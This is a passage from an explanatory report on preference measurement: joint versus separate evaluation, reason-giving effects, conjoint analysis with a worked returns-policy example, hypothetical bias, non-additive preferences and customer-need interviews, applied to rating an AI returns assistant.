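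The average offers in three further experiments show how large the shifts can be. The first two pairs come from the 1996 paper, as reported in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999). The ice cream pair comes from *Less Is Better*.

| Option | Offer when seen side by side | Offer when seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer with 70 relevant programs, grade average 3.0 out of 5 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
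| Programmer with 10 relevant programs, grade average 4.9 out of 5 | $31,200 | $32,700 |
| CD changer with better sound, holds 5 discs | $228 | $212 |
| CD changer with worse sound, holds 20 discs | $204 | $256 |
| 8 oz of ice cream in a 10 oz cup | $1.85 | $1.66 |
| 7 oz of ice cream in a 5 oz cup | $1.56 | $2.26 |

The ice cream experiment is the most troubling case for anyone who collects ratings, because it involves no trade-off. Both servings are the same brand, and one is larger. Yet students who saw only the smaller serving, heaped above the rim of its cup, offered 60 cents more than students who saw only the larger one, in a cup that looked half empty.

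That experiment had only 69 participants, but a larger study has since replicated its result. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated Hsee's 1998 experiments. SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference abstract, gives the results for 403 participants. Effect size here is measured by d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. For the ice cream judged alone, d fell from 0.74 in the original to 0.32. For another experiment, in which people judged the giver of a $45 scarf more generous than the giver of a $55 coat, it rose from 0.70 to 0.99. A third effect shrank from 0.97 to 0.76. Surprisingly, the replication gave weaker support to the more obvious finding, that people who see both options value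 the larger one more.

### Attributes that are hard to judge alone

Hsee's explanation is that people can't use an attribute, even one they care about, unless they know what counts as a good value. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Someone who sees one dictionary therefore judges it mostly by its cover. Someone who sees both notices that one has twice as many entries and takes that into account. Hsee calls an attribute "easy to evaluate" if people can judge it without a comparison, and he calls the general property "evaluability".

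Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues tested the first step of this explanation by asking 294 students to rate an imaginary applicant's potential to succeed at university from 0 to 10. The applicant had taken an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw one of four scores, and the researchers varied what the students knew about the exam.

| What the students knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
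|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average score is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| Scores run from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students given no background information rated the best possible score barely higher than the worst. Those who knew the average rated applicants above it as good and those below it as bad, but hardly distinguished between applicants on the same side. Only students who knew the range gave clearly different ratings to all four scores.

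The CD changer experiment provides the strongest evidence for the rest of the explanation, because Hsee could remove the reversal. Students saw sound quality as a distortion figure, .003% for one machine and .01% for the other, which meant little to most of them. He told another group that the figure for most machines runs from .002% to .012%. These students offered more for the machine with better sound whether they saw both machines ($222 against $186) or only one ($222 against $177). In an experiment with televisions, he gave both attributes as meaningless numbers, and again no reversal appeared.

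Once the students could interpret the distortion figure, both ways of asking gave the same order. This is consistent with their already having a fairly stable preference for good sound that they had been unable to apply. On that reading, the reversal came more from missing information than from preferences made up on the spot. The reversals in Slovic and Lichtenstein's bets are harder to explain this way, because people knew the odds and the prizes both when they chose and when they set a price.

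An attribute that is easy for a company to measure can be hard for a customer to judge. The retailer knows to the hour how long a refund took, but a customer who waited six days for a refund on split boots may have no idea whether that is slow. She would, however, recognise an accusation of lying at once. Hsee and colleagues note that yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a vase is broken, are often easy to judge alone. If the hypothesis carries over to customer service, one-at-a-time satisfaction scores should reflect an insult well enough but be poor at distinguishing a considerate reply from a very considerate one, because the customer has no other reply to compare it with.

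In the overfilled cup experiment, people who judged one serving compared the ice cream with its container because they had nothing else to compare it with. A customer who judges one refund may likewise compare it with what the shop promised. Suppose one retailer promises a refund within ten days and pays after seven, while another promises three days and pays after five. The slower retailer could well get the better ratings. A system that maximised those ratings might therefore raise them more easily through cautious promises than through fast refunds.

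A company could give raters the missing background, as Hsee did. It could tell them that most refunds take between one and fourteen days. This would probably make the ratings more informative, but it would also give the company some control over them, because the range it states partly determines how much the attribute counts. Hsee and colleagues explain that exam scores of 590 and 610 look further apart to someone who believes scores run from 550 to 650 than to someone who believes they run from 400 to 800.

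### Fair shares count for more when judged alone

In the first demonstration of these reversals, by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White in 1992, fairness had more influence when people rated options one at a time than when they compared them. Participants imagined a dispute with a neighbour over money from a vacant lot. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each side $500. When people compared the two, 75% found the unequal settlement more acceptable, but when they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal one more acceptable.

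Hsee and colleagues explain this by evaluability, or how easily people can judge an attribute on its own. It is hard to say whether $600 is a good settlement without another figure beside it, but anyone can see that $600 and $800 are unequal. When people compare the settlements directly, they can see the extra $100, and it outweighs the inequality. The researchers offered this explanation after the fact, and it rests on their judgement of which attribute was easier to evaluate. But Bazerman and other colleagues found a similar pattern in 1994 with business students and job offers. One offer had a higher salary, but the company paid similar people even more. The other had a lower salary, equal to what similar people were paid. The first did better when students compared the offers, and the second did better when they rated offers singly.

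So a retailer that trained a system on comparisons of settlements could conclude that its customers care little about equal treatment, while ratings of the same settlements would suggest that they care a lot. Both results depend on people seeing what the other party receives in each settlement, but a customer who rates a chat about her boots never sees this.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same AI replies

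In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal, Dang and Grover looked for such disagreements in judgements of language models' replies. They collected ratings of single replies and comparisons of pairs, and checked whether the reply with the higher rating also won the comparison. The two disagreed in about 60% of cases, both for human judges and for a language model acting as judge. Ties probably account for a good part of this, since two replies can easily get the same rating. But the human judges also seemed to favour denser replies when rating and to give more weight to accuracy when comparing. Evaluability would explain this difference, because a factual error is easier to notice when the reply next to it contradicts it.

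The form of the question also affected which trained model looked better. Models trained on comparisons beat models trained on ratings when judges compared each reply with a reference reply, but not when judges rated replies one at a time. A company that tests its assistant with the same kind of question it used in training may be measuring, in part, how well the assistant has adapted to that kind of question. The replies came from models now several generations old, so the 60% may not hold for current ones.

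Fageot and colleagues' method for combining ratings with comparisons assumes that both kinds of answer reflect a single score for each item. The ice cream result violates that assumption, because no single score can place the 7-ounce serving both above and below the 8-ounce one. A model could give each attribute one weight for ratings and another for comparisons, but the company would then have to decide which set of weights its system should use when optimising.

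### Asking people to explain themselves

Asking a customer why she disliked a company's reply may change her opinion of it. In the first of two experiments in *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students judged brands of strawberry jam. Those who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert tasters than those who did not. The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks report in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* that the students' rankings correlated with the experts' at 0.55 in the control group and 0.11 in the group that gave reasons, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

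In the second experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than the control group's. According to Wilson and Schooler, giving reasons draws attention to poor criteria, while evaluating many attributes pulls all the judgements towards the middle, so people distinguish less between the options. If that is right, a feedback form with separate boxes for speed, courtesy, clarity and fairness could blur the overall judgement it was meant to explain.

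Wilson's account of why reasons mislead starts from an earlier paper he wrote with Richard Nisbett. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their reactions. When asked why they reacted as they did, they name a cause that sounds plausible. For jam, the plausible causes are the ones easy to put into words, such as chunkiness. A student who has just written that a jam is too chunky may then lower her opinion of it, although chunkiness had little to do with her first reaction.

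Newell and Shanks raise several doubts about the jam experiment. Trained tasters have a vocabulary for jam that students lack, so the result may hold only for things that are hard to describe. The students' ratings also closely matched the reasons they gave, perhaps because they thought the experimenters were checking them for consistency. And most of them tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so their memories of the tastes had time to fade. In an early version, students who gave their reasons straight after each jam agreed more closely with the experts, but there were only five of them.

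Expert opinion is also a doubtful standard for a preference, because a student who likes a jam that experts dislike has made no mistake. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept this objection and use a better test, whether people remain happy with what they chose. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters: two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". About half of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about their studies. With no one watching, each woman then chose a poster to take home.

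In the control group, 20 of 21 women chose a painting, compared with 14 of 22 among those who had given reasons. The researchers telephoned about three and a half weeks later and asked whether the women had hung the poster and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. The women who had given reasons were about half a standard deviation less satisfied. Before choosing, they had liked their posters as much as the control group did, so the regret seems to have come later. Wilson and colleagues think the reasons faded and the women's original taste returned.

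The numbers are small, and a switch to a worse poster can't fully explain the lower satisfaction, because women who gave reasons and still chose a painting were also less satisfied than control women who chose one. The experiment is also not an independent replication, since Wilson led both studies. The effect may be limited to people who know little about the subject. In an earlier study by Wilson, Kraft and Dunn, people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after giving reasons, while knowledgeable people did not.

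Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues went further than Wilson and Schooler, reporting that people make better complex choices after a few minutes of distraction than after deliberate thought. Newell and Shanks recount that many researchers could not reproduce this. In a later experiment with almost 400 participants, about 60% chose the best option whether they had deliberated or not. In other studies, including one by Newell and Shanks, people said how important each attribute was to them, and most then chose the option their answers predicted, however much they had thought about it. This is evidence against a strong version of the claim that preferences are constructed, at least when a list of attributes describes the options, as it did for the fictional cars in these experiments. It is weaker evidence about jam, posters or the tone of an apology, where people may not have good words for what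 influences their choice.

The easiest precaution for a returns desk is to collect the rating before asking for a reason, so that the explanation can't influence the rating. This doesn't make the explanation more accurate, and inaccurate explanations are a problem in interviews too.

### Whether either way of judging deserves trust

Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that people's judgements are unreliable both when they compare options and when they judge each one alone, and that they are open to manipulation in both cases, for different reasons. He calls it "far too simple" to conclude that comparisons are better because they give people more information. A comparison can give too much weight to a difference that hardly affects anyone's experience, or the particular contrast can distort people's judgement. As Hsee had already pointed out, a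 seller who is strong on an attribute that is hard to judge alone gains from a direct comparison, while one who is strong on an easy attribute gains from avoiding it.

Some experiments support the worry about comparisons. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, argued that people who compare options overestimate how much a difference in quantity will affect their happiness, because they will later live with only one option. Anvari and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments. In the first, people imagined selling different numbers of copies of a book, such as 80 or 160. As in the original, those who saw the numbers together predicted more happiness from the larger sales than those who judged one number alone. The FORRT replication atlas, an online index of replication attempts, lists the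 overall result as mixed.

The customer with the split boots is in the same position as the author who sells 160 copies, because she sees only one of the candidate replies. If a judge prefers a reply only because it apologises twice instead of once, the customer may never notice the difference, so a single rating is the better guide to her experience. If a reply leaves out that she was entitled to a full refund, her rating will not reflect the omission because she doesn't know about it, but a judge who sees both replies will notice. For Sunstein, the choice between the two methods depends on the purpose, such as increasing consumers' welfare or preventing discrimination. On that view, a retailer has grounds to use single ratings for how a conversation felt and comparisons for what the customer could not have known, but the experiments provide no common scale for adding the two.

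## Surveys that ask customers to trade one attribute against another

If asked whether they want faster refunds, fewer questions and a human to talk to, customers will probably say yes to all three. A retailer with a limited budget needs to know how much of one they would give up for another. Conjoint analysis is a family of surveys that estimate this. Respondents judge descriptions of options that differ in several attributes at once, and an analyst works out from their judgements how much each attribute contributes to them. Paul Green, a marketing professor at the Wharton School, developed the technique from mathematical psychology. Researchers in health, transport and environmental economics use a closely related method, the discrete choice experiment.

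### A choice-based study step by step

In choice-based conjoint, respondents repeatedly pick the option they would take. Suppose the retailer with the returns assistant runs such a study (all numbers in this example are invented). The analyst chooses the attributes and the levels, or possible values, of each. The last column of the table shows the part-worths she estimates at the end.

| Attribute | Levels | Part-worths |
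|---|---|---|
| Time until the refund arrives | 10 days, 5 days, 1 day | 0, 0.5, 0.9 |
| Proof of the fault | Shop inspects the boots, customer sends a photo, none | 0, 0.3, 0.7 |
| Contact | Automated assistant only, human on request | 0, 0.6 |
| Return fee | €0, €5, €10, €20 | −0.04 per euro |

These levels combine into 72 possible policies, which make 2,556 pairs, too many for anyone to judge. The analyst uses a statistical design to select a small number of combinations in which the attributes vary independently, so that she can estimate each attribute's effect separately. Say she shows each of 300 customers 12 choice sets. Each set describes two policies and includes a third option, to reject both and buy elsewhere.

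To estimate the part-worths, the analyst assumes that a policy's score is the sum of the part-worths of its levels, and that the chance a customer picks the policy is exp(score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all the answers on offer. With only two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. A program searches for the part-worths that make the 3,600 recorded choices most probable. Only differences between scores affect these probabilities, so she sets the part-worth of one level of each attribute to zero as a reference.

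She can now predict choices between policies that nobody saw in the survey. A free service with a one-day refund, a photo check and no human contact scores 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. One that charges €5, refunds after five days, requires no proof and offers human contact scores 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.6. If buying elsewhere scores 1.1, the model predicts that 29% of customers would pick the free service, 44% the €5 service, and 27% neither. She can test such predictions on choice sets she left out of the estimation.

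### What a price for human contact means

Human contact has a part-worth of 0.6 and each euro lowers the score by 0.04, so the contact is worth 0.6/0.04 = €15. If two policies differ only in that one offers human contact and costs €15 more, their scores are equal and the model predicts that customers will split evenly between them. At the same fee, about 65% would choose the policy with human contact. Analysts like to convert part-worths to money partly because the ratio depends less on how carefully people answer. If the respondents had been twice as erratic, both 0.6 and 0.04 would have come out about half as large, and the contact would still be worth €15.

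Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) explain in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* that a whole option is usually priced by finding the highest price at which it still scores as well as choosing nothing. The policy with the human scores 1.8 without its fee, and buying elsewhere scores 1.1. Each euro of the fee lowers the score by 0.04, so customers would pay up to 0.7/0.04 = €17.50.

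The €15 figure summarises many customers and doesn't show how they differ. Everyone may value human contact at about €15, or half may be willing to pay €30 and half nothing, in which case the retailer would do better to sell human contact as an extra than to raise everyone's fee. Analysts can check this by estimating part-worths for each respondent with hierarchical Bayes, a method that uses the pattern in other respondents' answers to fill the gaps in each person's.

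It is harder to correct for differences in the situations respondents imagine, which the survey averages together. A customer who asks when her money will arrive may not care who answers, while one whose claim the shop has just refused may care a great deal. The survey also doesn't measure why people want a human. Some want a person with the authority to make an exception, and others expect a person to believe them. A retailer that added staff who could only read from the assistant's script would provide the human contact it had priced, but possibly nothing that customers valued in it.

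### Ratings and best–worst answers

In ratings-based conjoint, an older form, the respondent scores each policy, for instance from 0 to 10. The analyst usually fits the ratings with linear regression, so the part-worths are in rating points. If policies with a human contact score 1.2 points higher on average than the same policies without one, the part-worth of a human contact is 1.2. Shoppers choose between products and rarely rate them before buying, so the analyst needs an extra assumption to predict sales from ratings.

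In best–worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere invented in 1987, respondents pick the best and the worst item in a short list. If a customer sees four items and picks A as best and D as worst, the analyst knows her answer for five of the six possible pairs, all but B against C. In the simplest version, the items are statements without levels or prices, such as "the shop believes me", "the refund arrives quickly" and "everyone gets the same treatment". The method suits soft values because people tend to mark everything as quite important on ordinary importance scales. A simple score for an item is the number of times people picked it as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst. This score only places the item relative to the rest of the list and gives no exchange rate with money. To get one, the analyst has to ask respondents to pick the best and worst of several policies described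 by attributes that include a fee.

### Putting a soft value into words

Human contact is easy to describe. To include being believed in the survey, someone has to name it as an attribute and write out its levels. "The shop trusts you" and "the shop distrusts you" would make poor levels, since hardly anyone would pick distrust and the words don't tell the retailer what to do. The proof levels in the table are more concrete, but they mix the effort of taking a photo with the suspicion that the request may imply.

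The analyst could separate effort from suspicion with two levels that require the same photo. In one, the shop says the courier needs the photo for a damage claim. In the other, the shop says it wants to check the customer's account of the damage. The difference between the two part-worths would be a fair estimate of how much people mind the suspicion, at least when it is worded this way.

The survey measures reactions to its wording, because respondents haven't received the reply it describes. One may read "polite but brief" as efficient and another as cold. A quality that people recognise but can't describe is even harder to include. The analyst could show respondents actual apologies instead of descriptions, but the results would then be less reliable for apologies in general than for the ones shown.

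A survey cannot estimate a part-worth for an attribute it leaves out, and the results may not show that anything is missing. Suppose customers resent shops that log their claims for fraud monitoring, but the survey never mentions logging. The model can still fit their choices well, because logging never varied between the options. Respondents may also guess at what the survey leaves out. Someone who reads that a shop asks for no proof may assume that it is generous in other ways, and the part-worth of "no proof" then includes that guess. Analysts often draw up the list of attributes from interviews, so the survey also omits whatever the interviews missed.

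These surveys can, though, avoid the problem that separate questions about Lena and Omar raised for equal treatment. A conjoint option can describe a whole policy, so "customers with the same fault always get the same refund" can be one of the levels. People may well choose it in a survey, where their choice has no consequences for them.

### Stated and real willingness to pay

The gap between what people say they would pay and what they do pay is called hypothetical bias. To measure it, researchers need people to spend their own money and gain nothing by misstating the most they would pay. In the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak lottery, a participant names the most she would pay for an item, and the researcher then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the one she named, she must buy at the drawn price; otherwise she can't buy. Naming too little could make her miss a price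 she would have been happy to pay, and naming too much could make her pay more than the item is worth to her, so her best strategy is to name her true value.

Schmidt and Bijmolt pooled 77 studies that measured hypothetical and real willingness to pay for the same product or service, with more than 20,000 observations of each kind. Hypothetical amounts averaged about 21% higher than real ones. The gap was larger for more valuable products and for specialty goods, which people put the most effort into searching for. Before averaging, they removed two of the 117 results, in which people had overstated their real willingness to pay by a factor of eight or nine.

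In the pooled results, indirect methods such as conjoint had a hypothetical bias about 10 percentage points larger than that of direct questions. This contradicts the advice in pricing textbooks, which warn against asking people directly what they would pay and recommend conjoint instead. Their reasoning is that a direct question makes people unusually conscious of the price, and some may answer low in the hope of influencing it. Perhaps thinking hard about the price offsets some of people's tendency to overstate what they would pay.

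If the average bias applied to the returns example, the human contact would really be worth about €12.40. That adjustment is a guess, because the studies priced whole products and services, not single attributes. Measuring real willingness to pay also requires a finished product or service that people can buy. A shop could sell access to a human, and a researcher could auction it, but shops do not sell the experience of being believed, so an analyst has no real price to compare with the stated one.

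Hypothetical bias also depends on whether people are gaining something or giving it up. A 2001 meta-analysis by John List and Craig Gallet found less of it when people stated what they would pay for something than when they stated what they would accept to go without it. Many hard-to-measure values at a returns desk involve losses, so the retailer has to ask the kind of question people answer less reliably, such as what would make up for an accusation.

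### Making the choices count

Respondents in an incentive-aligned conjoint study know they may receive what they choose. In *Incentive-aligned Conjoint Analysis*, Ding, Grewal and Liechty (2005) compared such studies with ordinary hypothetical ones. Their first experiment took place in a Chinese restaurant at dinnertime, with dinner specials as the options. To give people a reason to answer truthfully, the researchers selected one of each participant's choices at random and made it binding. The incentive-aligned survey predicted choices held out of the estimation better than the hypothetical one did.

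They repeated the comparison with snacks. The incentive-aligned survey correctly predicted people's top two choices in 36% of cases, compared with 16% for the hypothetical survey.

Surveys that give respondents what they choose normally need every option to exist. Ding (2007), in *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis*, devised a procedure that needs only one real product. The researcher uses a respondent's choices to estimate how much the respondent would pay for that product, then enters the amount in a Becker–DeGroot–Marschak lottery, so careless answers can cost the respondent money. In a test with iPod packages, the procedure predicted purchases substantially better than a standard conjoint survey.

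Average respondents find that procedure hard to understand. *A simple mechanism to incentive-align conjoint experiments* proposes an easier one for companies with several real versions of a product, in which each respondent receives the version her answers imply she would rank highest. This mechanism also predicted better than hypothetical choices. In *Barter Markets for Conjoint Analysis*, respondents traded products with one another. Barter predicted better than even the incentive-aligned choice survey across three product categories, in tests straight afterwards and two weeks later, but it demanded more of participants. The evidence for incentives is consistent, but Min Ding co-wrote all four papers, so they are not independent.

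A retailer could align a returns survey in the same way by telling customers that it will draw one of their twelve answers and apply the policy they chose, including the fee, to their next return. This would work for speed, photo checks and human contact, but not for tact, because the retailer can't guarantee that the next reply will be tactful.

Asking customers for ratings instead of choices seems to change the results only modestly. Karniouchina, Moore and colleagues (2009), in *Issues in the use of ratings-based versus choice-based conjoint analysis*, found reasonably small differences between the two sets of part-worths, and no real difference in which products the two methods predicted would attract the most customers. The largest systematic difference was that attributes rich in associations, such as brand name, tended to count for more in ratings, while attributes that are easy to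 compare, such as price, were likely to count for more in choices.

Courtesy and trust seem closer to a brand name than to a price in this respect, so a ratings-based study would probably give them more weight than a choice-based one. Small differences can also grow when an analyst divides one part-worth by another. If the ratings-based study put 20% more weight on human contact and 20% less on the fee, the price of the contact would rise from €15 to €22.50. Karniouchina and colleagues recommend choice-based surveys, partly because they predicted individuals' choices slightly better.

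### When the parts do not add up

All these prices depend on adding part-worths, which assumes that human contact is worth the same €15 whether the shop has granted the refund or refused it. Analysts can include interaction terms, which give particular combinations a bonus or a penalty, but they have to think of each term first, and each one takes more answers to estimate. Researchers often don't check whether their model's assumptions hold. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, cite a review of 83 biomedical papers that assumed a linear model and needed to check that assumption, of which only 15 did so directly.

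Kitch and Shah study people who rate something on several criteria and also give it an overall score. They assume only that a better rating on one criterion never lowers the overall score. This allows preferences that no weighted sum can reproduce. Suppose a customer rates speed and courtesy from 1 to 3. When service is poor, courtesy matters more to her, so she prefers speed 1 with courtesy 2 to speed 2 with courtesy 1. When service is decent, speed matters more, so she prefers speed 3 with courtesy 2 to speed 2 with courtesy 3. A weighted sum would have to give courtesy the larger weight to fit her first preference and speed the larger weight to fit her second.

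They prove that similar contradictions can make much richer formulas fail, including ones that rescale each criterion and add interactions. For some preferences, even the best such formula has an error above a fixed level, however many criteria there are. The best formula without interactions can also put a fixed share of all pairs of options in the wrong order. These are worst cases, and the proofs don't show how close real customers come to them.

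A weighted sum can also mislead a company about which criterion matters more. Suppose customers are satisfied only when the refund is fast and the reply is courteous, so that both matter equally. The company's records contain 100 cases with a fast refund and a courteous reply, 300 with a fast refund and a rude reply, and 100 with a slow refund and a courteous reply. If satisfaction counts as 1 and dissatisfaction as 0, the best-fitting weighted sum (with no constant term) gives courtesy a weight of 0.43 and speed 0.14. Courtesy looks three times as important only because fast, rude cases were three times as common as slow, courteous ones. Kitch and Shah prove that uneven data can reverse the true order of importance. A designed survey has an advantage over records of past service because the analyst can show each combination equally often.

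Travellers on Tripadvisor give hotels one to five stars for value, rooms, location, cleanliness, service and sleep quality, and for the stay overall. Kitch and Shah predicted the overall rating from the other six, using both a weighted sum and their own method, which can depart from a weighted sum as far as the data justify. In 332,349 reviews from 2019, their method reduced the average squared error from 0.245 to 0.217, or about 12%. For business, couples' and family trips over several years, the reduction was about 8%.

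Most of the remaining error comes from travellers who give the same six ratings but different overall ratings, a difference that no formula based on those six ratings could predict. After subtracting an estimate of this error, Kitch and Shah found that in the 2019 reviews the weighted sum had an error of 0.041 and their method had an error of 0.013, which is 69% lower. The reductions for the three types of trip were between 54% and 61%.

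A weighted sum is therefore good enough for predicting the next traveller's overall rating, but it is a worse guide for an optimisation system, which looks for changes that raise the score. With the other criteria at three stars, raising service from one star to two increased the overall rating a lot, while raising it from four to five made almost no difference. A weighted sum gives both steps the same value, so a system that maximised it could let service fall from two stars to one in exchange for raising another criterion from four to five, even though guests would notice the fall far more.

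Reviewers for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, departed from a weighted sum in a different way. An extra point for a paper's soundness, presentation or contribution added about 0.4 points to its overall rating when its other criteria scored low, but about 1.2 points when they scored high. These reviewers are expert judges rather than customers, but a similar pattern is plausible at a returns desk, where a warm tone may add little for a customer who hasn't got her money back.

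Collecting more answers does not remove the error caused by using the wrong formula. In a simulation in which only the weakest criterion counted, the weighted sum's error was about 1.2 times that of Kitch and Shah's method with 50 answers and more than 13 times with 1,000. Their method is more flexible, but it may need many more answers when there are many criteria. Halving the general upper limit they prove on its error takes roughly four times as many answers with two criteria and 64 times as many with six.

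Some people apply thresholds, which a plain weighted sum can't express. In a 2025 interview study by Keswani and colleagues, which Kitch and Shah cite, 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules to decide who should get a donated kidney. For example, a customer might reject every returns policy under which the shop accuses her and accept every other one, whatever the fee.

### Customers who refuse the trade

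Such a customer would not accept any amount of money in return for being accused. In a choice survey, she always picks the policy that avoids an accusation, or answers "neither" when both policies involve one. If the retailer asks what discount would make up for being accused, she may leave the box blank or write an absurd sum. Economists who use surveys to value forests or clean air call such replies protest answers, because the respondent is rejecting the question instead of reporting a value. They commonly ask a follow-up question to distinguish people who object to paying from people who place no value on the thing, and then exclude the objectors from the analysis.

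The result depends on how the analyst treats people who refuse to name a price. Suppose 80 of 100 customers would pay €15 on average for a guarantee that the shop will never accuse them without evidence, and 20 refuse to name a price because they think the shop owes them that anyway. The average is €15 if the analyst leaves out the 20 and €12 if the analyst counts them as zeros. Leaving them out assumes that they resemble everyone else, while counting them as zeros treats customers who may care most as if they did not care at all. In a choice survey, people who ignore the fee make the whole sample look less sensitive to price, which raises the estimate of what customers would pay for the guarantee.

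Some people refuse to make a trade because they think the trade itself is wrong. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied what they call taboo trade-offs, which weigh a sacred value against money. Participants judged a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital a million dollars, and they thought less of him if he deliberated for a long time, even when he then saved the boy. Few people would call being believed about a pair of boots sacred, but a customer who learned that the shop had calculated what discount would make up for an accusation might also think less of the shop.

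The usual defence of pricing such values is that leaving them out implicitly prices them at zero. An optimisation system with no term for accusations gives them no weight, and in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model the omitted attributes fall to their minimum. On this argument, even a rough price is closer to the truth than zero. Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman disputed this for environmental surveys in *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better Than No Number?* (1994). They argued that the answers did not measure people's preferences for the thing being valued, and opposed using them to assess damages or weigh costs against benefits. If they are right about a given survey, its price could be so high that zero would be closer to the truth.

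A retailer can also protect something customers value with a rule. It might forbid the assistant to question a customer's honesty until a person has reviewed the case, and let the system optimise everything else. The rule still implies a price. If it costs €9,000 a year and protects 600 customers, the retailer is spending €15 on each. But the retailer doesn't have to ask customers for that figure, and the system can't break the rule, however much money that would save.

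How accurate a price estimate needs to be depends on the decision. If a human contact costs the retailer €6 per customer, an estimate that customers value it at €15 could be 50% too high and the contact would still be worth more than it costs. If the contact costs €14, an overstatement of 21%, the average in Schmidt and Bijmolt's data, is enough to reverse the decision.

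## Interviews and open-ended questions, by people and by language models

An interviewer who asks a customer about her last return can learn of concerns that a choice survey didn't list, such as her annoyance that the shop logged her claim for fraud monitoring. But her answer is a story, and someone has to convert it into a number before an optimisation system can use it.

### From interviews to a ranked list of needs

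In Quality Function Deployment, a planning method that began at Mitsubishi's Kobe shipyards in 1972, product developers list what customers need and link each need to measurable features of the product. Griffin and Hauser (1991), in *The Voice of the Customer*, studied how companies draw up the list. They define a need as a benefit in the customer's own words, not a solution or a measurement. A monitor buyer, for example, wants lines "to look like straight lines with no stair-step effect". A team that wrote down "more dots per inch" would miss other ways to achieve this. Hewlett-Packard improved the graphics of its laser printer by rearranging the dots, and sold the new model for less than the old one. Similarly, a customer at a returns desk who asks for "an instant refund" is naming a solution. The need might be to have the money by the end of the month, or to have the shop take the customer's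 word.

In a typical study, an interviewer talks to each of 10 to 30 customers for about an hour and keeps probing until nothing new comes up. Several people read the transcripts, mark the needs and merge duplicates, which usually leaves 200 to 400. The team, or sometimes a group of customers, sorts these into five to ten broad needs with more detailed ones beneath them. The company then measures how important each need is and how well existing products meet it. Some teams multiply a need's importance by the gap between the best competitor and their own product. If customers rate the importance of being believed at 6 and the shop trails the best competitor by 3 points, that need scores 18. A fast refund with an importance of 9 and a gap of 1 scores 9, so the shop should address the need to be believed first.

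To find out how many interviews are enough, Griffin and Hauser interviewed 30 potential customers of picnic baskets, coolers and similar food carriers. Seven analysts or teams of analysts found 220 needs in the transcripts. Of these, 38 came from only one customer each, while the most common came from 24. On average, 20 interviews yielded over 90% of the needs found in all 30.

That figure leaves out needs that none of the 30 mentioned. To estimate how many were missed, Griffin and Hauser assumed that each need has its own probability p of coming up in an interview, so n interviews find it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. They fitted a distribution of p to the counts and concluded that 30 interviews had found 89.8% of all needs. By the same formula, 10 interviews would find about 70% and 20 about 84%.

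The missing tenth consists mostly of needs that few people mention. Ten interviews will almost certainly reveal a need that half of customers mention, but 30 interviews have less than a 50% chance of revealing one that 2% mention. Some of these needs matter a great deal. Griffin and Hauser note that customers often don't mention a need because they don't expect anyone to meet it, yet agree that it is important once somebody points it out. Their example is a concentrated Japanese detergent that took up far less space in shops and homes. How often people mention a need can therefore be a poor guide to its importance, and a company should show the finished list to other customers before ranking it.

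The list also depends on who reads the transcripts. On average, one analyst found 54% of the needs, with a range from 45% to 68%. The professional in qualitative research was near the bottom, and the engineering teams, after half an hour of training, were near the top. A comparison with only one professional is weak evidence about professionals in general, but the result is a good reason to use several readers. A separate study of office equipment found no benefit from people prompting each other in group discussions. One two-hour focus group revealed 50% of the known needs, and two one-hour interviews revealed 51%.

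*Transforming the Voice of the Customer* (2025) describes a language model trained to reword sentences from interviews and reviews as customer needs. Analysts still conduct the interviews, pick out the sentences and prune the list of needs, but the paper reports that the model lets them cover much more material.

### Answers that do not fit a single number

Even with a good list of needs, a company has to learn how much each one matters to a particular customer. Most systems need this as numerical weights, but Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012) argue in *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* that people don't think in that form. Someone may know that she prefers 30 days of holiday to 28 without knowing whether she likes it 2.5 times as much.

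Pommeranz and colleagues had 32 people, mainly students and researchers in information technology, express preferences about holidays in eight ways. The 27 holidays combined three locations, three kinds of accommodation and three types, such as a city trip. After each task, they rated how much effort it took and how much they liked it. Ranking all 27 holidays took the most effort and was the least popular. Judging one attribute at a time, for example by ordering the Alps, the Mediterranean and Scandinavia, took little effort and was fairly popular.

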